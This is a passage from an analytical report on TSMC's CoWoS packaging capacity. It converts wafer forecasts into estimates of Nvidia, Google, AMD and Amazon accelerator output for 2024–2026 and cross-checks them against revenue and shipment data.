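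The yield of the compute dies doesn't change the number of packages on a CoWoS wafer, because TSMC tests the dies first and places only good ones on the interposer. Defective dies increase the number of processor wafers Nvidia has to buy. Epoch AI centres its yield estimate for B200 dies on 60%, because large dies often contain defects. Multiplying 16 by 60% would wrongly give fewer than ten B200s per CoWoS wafer.

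### Compute dies per wafer

Multiplying packages per wafer by compute dies per package gives a fairer comparison between generations. The table uses Morgan Stanley's counts and die sizes. Its last column gives the total area of the compute dies, because some designers use a few large dies and others use many small ones.

| Accelerator | Packages per wafer | Compute dies per package | Compute dies per wafer | Compute-die area per wafer (mm²) |
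|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 22,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 14 | 2 | 28 | 23,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 13,600 |
| Google TPU v7p | 16 | 2 | 32 | 22,400 |
| Google TPU v8i | 12 | 2 | 24 | 19,200 |
| Google TPU v8t | 20 | 2 | 40 | 32,000 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 17 | 2 | 34 | 23,800 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 29 | 1 | 29 | 20,300 |
| AMD MI350 | 12 | 8 | 96 | 10,600 |
| AMD MI400 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 8,800 |

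From Hopper to Blackwell, the number of packages per wafer fell by almost half, while the number of compute dies per wafer rose from 27 to 28. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* quotes Nvidia as saying it would convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. Each converted wafer therefore produces about half as many "GPUs", if the word means packages, but carries almost the same amount of processor silicon.

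Rubin would break that pattern. At eight packages per wafer, each wafer would hold 16 Rubin compute dies, 43% fewer than the B300's 28. At 12 packages, it would hold 24, only 14% fewer. The dispute over Rubin's interposer therefore affects estimates of how much processor silicon TSMC can package in 2026.

AMD's high die counts are misleading without the area column, because each compute die measures only 110 mm². The area is low partly because AMD stacks dies on top of one another using TSMC's SoIC process, and the table counts only the compute dies.

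## Turning wafer capacity into chip output and checking the result

Estimating a year's chip output from a capacity figure in wafers per month takes seven steps:

1. Average the monthly capacity over the year and multiply by 12.
2. Decide whether to include packaging lines outside TSMC.
3. Take the customer's share of the wafers.
4. Remove the customer's wafers for CPUs and networking chips.
5. Split the remaining wafers by product.
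6. Multiply each product's wafers by its packages per wafer.
7. Shift the result by about eight weeks to get sales.

### Averaging capacity over the year

Most published capacity figures are for the end of a year, when capacity is at its highest. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes steady growth in between. The midpoints give an average of about 54,000 wafers a month, or 645,000 for 2025. Multiplying the year-end figure of 70,000 by 12 gives 840,000, which is 30% too high.

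| Year | Wafers per month, start to end of year | Wafers over the year | Year-end figure × 12 | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14,500 to 37,500 | 312,000 | 450,000 | 44% |
| 2025 | 37,500 to 70,000 | 645,000 | 840,000 | 30% |
| 2026 | 70,000 to 130,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,560,000 | 30% |

Capacity doesn't always grow steadily, as 2023 shows. TSMC was making at most 8,000 wafers a month in the middle of that year. If it stayed at 8,000 through June and then grew steadily to 14,500 by the end of the year, it made about 116,000 wafers in 2023, close to the 117,000 that Chan and colleagues give for worldwide demand. They put TSMC at 10,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022, and assuming steady growth from that figure to 14,500 gives 147,000 wafers for 2023.

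The 2024 total is also uncertain by at least 10%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers that year, or 53.4% of supply, which implies a supply of 350,000 wafers instead of 312,000.

### Capacity at the end of 2026

Forecasts of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 have risen by almost half since mid-2025. DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers a month then, and JPMorgan expected 115,000 in January 2026, according to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026). In March, Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. Equipment makers quoted in July by Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) expected more than 130,000, up from an original plan of 110,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) still gave 130,000 in September, so that is the best figure to use.

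Raising the year-end figure from 88,000 to 130,000 increases December capacity by 48% but total wafers for 2026 by only 27%, because both cases start the year at 70,000.

The forecasts differ much more on other companies' lines. JPMorgan expected outside packagers, mainly ASE and Amkor, to add 12,000–15,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Chan and colleagues put the figure at 50,000, and TrendForce relayed an estimate of 50,000–60,000. Part of the gap may come from what each source counts. JPMorgan counts only the step that attaches dies to the interposer wafer, while ASE also mounts finished modules on substrates for TSMC. Including that work would count the same packages twice.

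The capacity and demand figures need to cover the same packaging lines. Chan and colleagues forecast demand of 1.48 million wafers for 2026, including those handled by outside packagers. Their year-end capacity figures for TSMC alone average 1.14 million wafers a year, and the outside lines add about 440,000. Demand would use 94% of the combined capacity but exceed TSMC's own by 30%.

### Nvidia in 2026

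Chan and colleagues put Nvidia's share at 875,000 wafers in 2026, or 59% of the total. It was 45% in 2023, 54% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, so using one year's share to estimate the next is risky. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share to fall again in 2027 as AMD uses more CoWoS for processors.

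| Product | Wafers | Packages per wafer | GPU packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 390,000 | 14 | 5.46 million |
| Rubin | 260,000 | 8 | 2.08 million |
| H200 | 75,000 | 27 | 2.03 million |
| Vera CPU | 90,000 | – | none |
| Networking and related chips | 60,000 | – | none |
| Total | 875,000 | – | 9.57 million |

About one wafer in six carries no GPUs. Multiplying all 875,000 by the B300's 14 would give 12.25 million packages, 28% too many.

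The split between B300 and Rubin matters nearly as much. Together they take 650,000 wafers and yield 7.54 million packages. The same wafers would yield 9.1 million packages if all were used for B300s, and only 5.2 million if all were used for Rubins. Every 10,000 wafers that Nvidia moves from Rubin to the B300 adds 60,000 packages. This shift was already happening in January, when JPMorgan cut its Rubin forecast and raised its forecast for B300 systems because the new HBM4 memory was late.

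These 650,000 wafers are all CoWoS-L. Chan and colleagues expect TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity to double from 40,000 to 80,000 wafers a month during 2026, which makes about 720,000 over the year if growth is steady. They assign 740,000 wafers across all customers, about 3% more, so TSMC would fall slightly short unless it adds more of the new capacity early in the year.

The table's H200 figure is the least certain. JPMorgan expected Amkor to package 400,000–500,000 H200s in 2026, about a quarter of that number. Using JPMorgan's figure would reduce Nvidia's total to about 8 million.

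Morgan Stanley's forecast was much lower a year earlier. According to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), the bank expected in July 2025 that Nvidia would use 595,000 wafers in 2026, including 510,000 at TSMC. It expected Nvidia to ship 5.4 million chips, including 2.4 million Rubins. At eight per wafer, the Rubins would need 300,000 wafers. The other 3 million chips would need 214,000 at 14 per wafer. The total of 514,000 is very close to the 510,000 forecast for TSMC, so Morgan Stanley was probably already using the same packages per wafer.

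If so, the forecast rose because of wafers and product mix, not conversion factors. GPU wafers at TSMC increased by 27%, while the packages from them increased by 40% because Rubin's share of the wafers fell from 59% to 40%. The H200s were in addition to this increase.

Other forecasts of Nvidia's 2026 wafers fall between the two from Morgan Stanley. In October 2025, UBS forecast 678,000, and in January 2026, JPMorgan forecast 700,000. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report of 800,000–850,000. For any product except Rubin, the wafer allocation is more uncertain than the number of packages per wafer.

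### From packaging to sales

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells a GPU eight weeks after the package enters TSMC's CoWoS line, with a plausible range of six to ten weeks. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the wafers used for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

While capacity is growing, the lag makes a year's sales smaller than its production. Chips sold in 2026 come from wafers that entered packaging between early November 2025 and early November 2026. On the path from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, about 1.09 million wafers enter packaging in that period, 9% fewer than in the calendar year. If Nvidia's wafers follow the same path, the lag reduces the 9.57 million packages by almost 0.9 million. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates a supply of 580,000–625,000 wafers after adjusting for the lag.

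Unsold chips have already used CoWoS wafers, so they widen the gap between production and sales. Epoch AI estimates that the American export restrictions of April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000–700,000 unsold H20s, a weaker version of the H100 made for China. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

### Working backwards from revenue

Epoch AI runs the calculation in the opposite direction. It uses chip designers' revenue to estimate how many chips they sold, then works out how many wafers those chips needed.

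Nvidia's financial year to January 2025 shows how this works. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from AI computing. The prices and revenue shares in Epoch AI's sales model then give:

- H20: 13% of revenue at about $12,200 each, or 1.1 million chips
- Blackwell: $11 billion at about $37,000 each, or 0.3 million chips
- H100 and H200: the remaining $78 billion at about $28,200 each, or 2.8 million chips

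The total is about 4.2 million chips. At 27 H100, H200 or H20 chips per wafer, and 13 early Blackwells per wafer after yield losses, these chips needed about 166,000 wafers. Epoch AI's full model, which also allows for the lag and for unsold chips, gives 187,000 wafers for calendar 2024.

Chan and colleagues assign Nvidia 200,000 wafers in 2024. If all of them were H200 wafers, at 27 packages each, they would make 5.4 million GPUs, 30% more than the revenue supports. Some of the difference is inventory, and some is wafers that TSMC was already using for Blackwell.

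Epoch AI compares its wafer estimates with JPMorgan's, and the Morgan Stanley note allows a second comparison:

| Customer and year | Epoch AI | JPMorgan | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 200,000 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 | – | 425,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| Google (banks: Broadcom), 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | 68,000 |
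| Google (banks: Broadcom), 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 85,000 |

Nvidia's 2024 figures are within 7% of each other, but the 2025 ones differ by 13%. The figures in the Google rows are not quite comparable because the banks' figures are for Broadcom, which handles production of Google's TPUs, and may include chips for other customers, such as Meta.

### What agreement on wafers proves

Matching wafer totals do not confirm the number of packages per wafer. Epoch AI calculates its wafer total by dividing the number of chips by the number of working packages per wafer, so the total is still correct if both numbers are too low by the same proportion.

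Chip counts can be wrong by enough to hide an error in the number of packages per wafer. Epoch AI's sales model gives 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Making 2.54 million Blackwells at 13.5 working packages per wafer takes about 188,000 wafers, and so does making 3 million at 16 per wafer. If a bank estimated 188,000 wafers from its own sources, its estimate would fit both combinations.

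Other errors have been larger. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon later disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. According to Epoch AI's changelog, its Nvidia model once used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the chip counts too low.

The comparisons are also not fully independent. Epoch AI supports its own estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS by citing those of the trade site SemiWiki, which is also one of its main sources for total capacity. Nvidia's disclosed chip totals are better evidence, because the chip count can be checked against them separately from the wafer count.

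### Full packaging lines set a lower limit

Periods when TSMC's lines were nearly full provide a stronger check on the number of packages per wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. If the true number of packages per wafer were 10% lower for every chip, the same output would have needed 110% of capacity in early 2025, which is impossible.

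The limit is less strict in practice because the capacity figure is a range. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, TSMC had about 7% more wafers in that quarter, so the factor could be about 7% lower. If the chip counts were also 15% too high, the factor could be about a fifth lower in total. The true figure for the H200 could then be 21 or 22, but not 14.

The check also depends on when chips were made. Epoch AI calls early 2025 a "fragile quarter" because demand exceeds supply in many runs of its simulation. The unsold H20s alone needed about 24,000 wafers, almost a fifth of a quarter's capacity at the time, and Epoch AI had to estimate when Nvidia made them.

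Full CoWoS lines do not set an upper limit on the number of packages per wafer, because a higher number would only mean that the designers needed fewer wafers and left some capacity unused or available to others.

Later quarters provide less evidence about the number of packages per wafer, because the four designers' use of CoWoS fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025. By the final quarter they were buying 97% of the world's HBM, so memory had become the tighter limit. Multiplying CoWoS capacity by packages per wafer would overstate output for that period.

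Packaging was short again in 2026. TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's most advanced processor wafers were also short. Rubin and the newest TPUs need 3 nm wafers, and SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027 (*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*). The CoWoS wafer calculation therefore gives an upper limit for these chips.

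### Testing the 2026 forecasts against TPU shipments

Google's TPUs allow a partial check on the 2026 forecasts. Chan and colleagues expect 4.08 million TPUs from 265,000 wafers, or 15.4 per wafer. JPMorgan's January forecast was 3.7 million from 248,000 wafers, or 14.9 per wafer if Broadcom's whole allocation goes to TPUs.

Epoch AI's shipment estimates cover the TPUs that Google buys through Broadcom. Morgan Stanley forecasts 3.28 million of these, an average of 820,000 a quarter, with the rest of its total coming through MediaTek. Epoch AI estimates about 441,000 for the first quarter, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000. Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You, puts the third quarter at roughly 800,000, up about 65% from the second, which implies about 485,000 for the second quarter.

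Those three quarters add up to about 1.73 million, so shipments would have to almost double again in the fourth, to 1.55 million, to reach the Morgan Stanley figure. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom forecast a 30% rise in AI chip revenue for its next financial quarter, from $16.7 billion to $21.7 billion. If TPU shipments grew at that rate, Broadcom would deliver about 1.04 million in the fourth quarter and 2.8 million in the year, about 15% below the Morgan Stanley figure. This estimate is rough because Broadcom's quarters don't match the calendar and its AI revenue includes networking chips and other customers' accelerators. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* notes that Broadcom had just started shipping an accelerator for OpenAI.

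A shortfall could occur even if 14 or 15 packages per wafer is not too high. Morgan Stanley multiplies calendar 2026 wafers by chips per wafer, but Broadcom will not deliver TPUs packaged in November and December until early 2027. The wafer allocation may also have been too optimistic. Chan and colleagues allocate 315,000 TSMC CoWoS-S wafers for 2026, including 285,000 to Broadcom and MediaTek. However, they put TSMC's CoWoS-S capacity at 20,000 wafers a month at both the start and the end of the year, which comes to only 240,000 for the year.

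### Projecting growth when packages get larger

A projection that Epoch AI published in 2024 assumed that chip output would grow as fast as packaging wafers, with die size fixed. That works only while each wafer holds the same number of chips. The corrected formula is:

growth in packages = growth in wafers × (new packages per wafer ÷ old packages per wafer)

TSMC's yearly CoWoS wafer count grows about 3.8-fold from 2024 to 2026. If each wafer held 27 packages in 2024 and holds 11.6 in 2026 (the average for Nvidia's B300 and Rubin wafers), the number of packages grows only 1.7-fold.

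The correction is much smaller for compute dies. With two dies in each newer package, a wafer holds 23 dies instead of 27, so the number of dies grows 3.3-fold. If a wafer holds 12 Rubins instead of eight, the number grows about 3.8-fold, almost as fast as the number of wafers.
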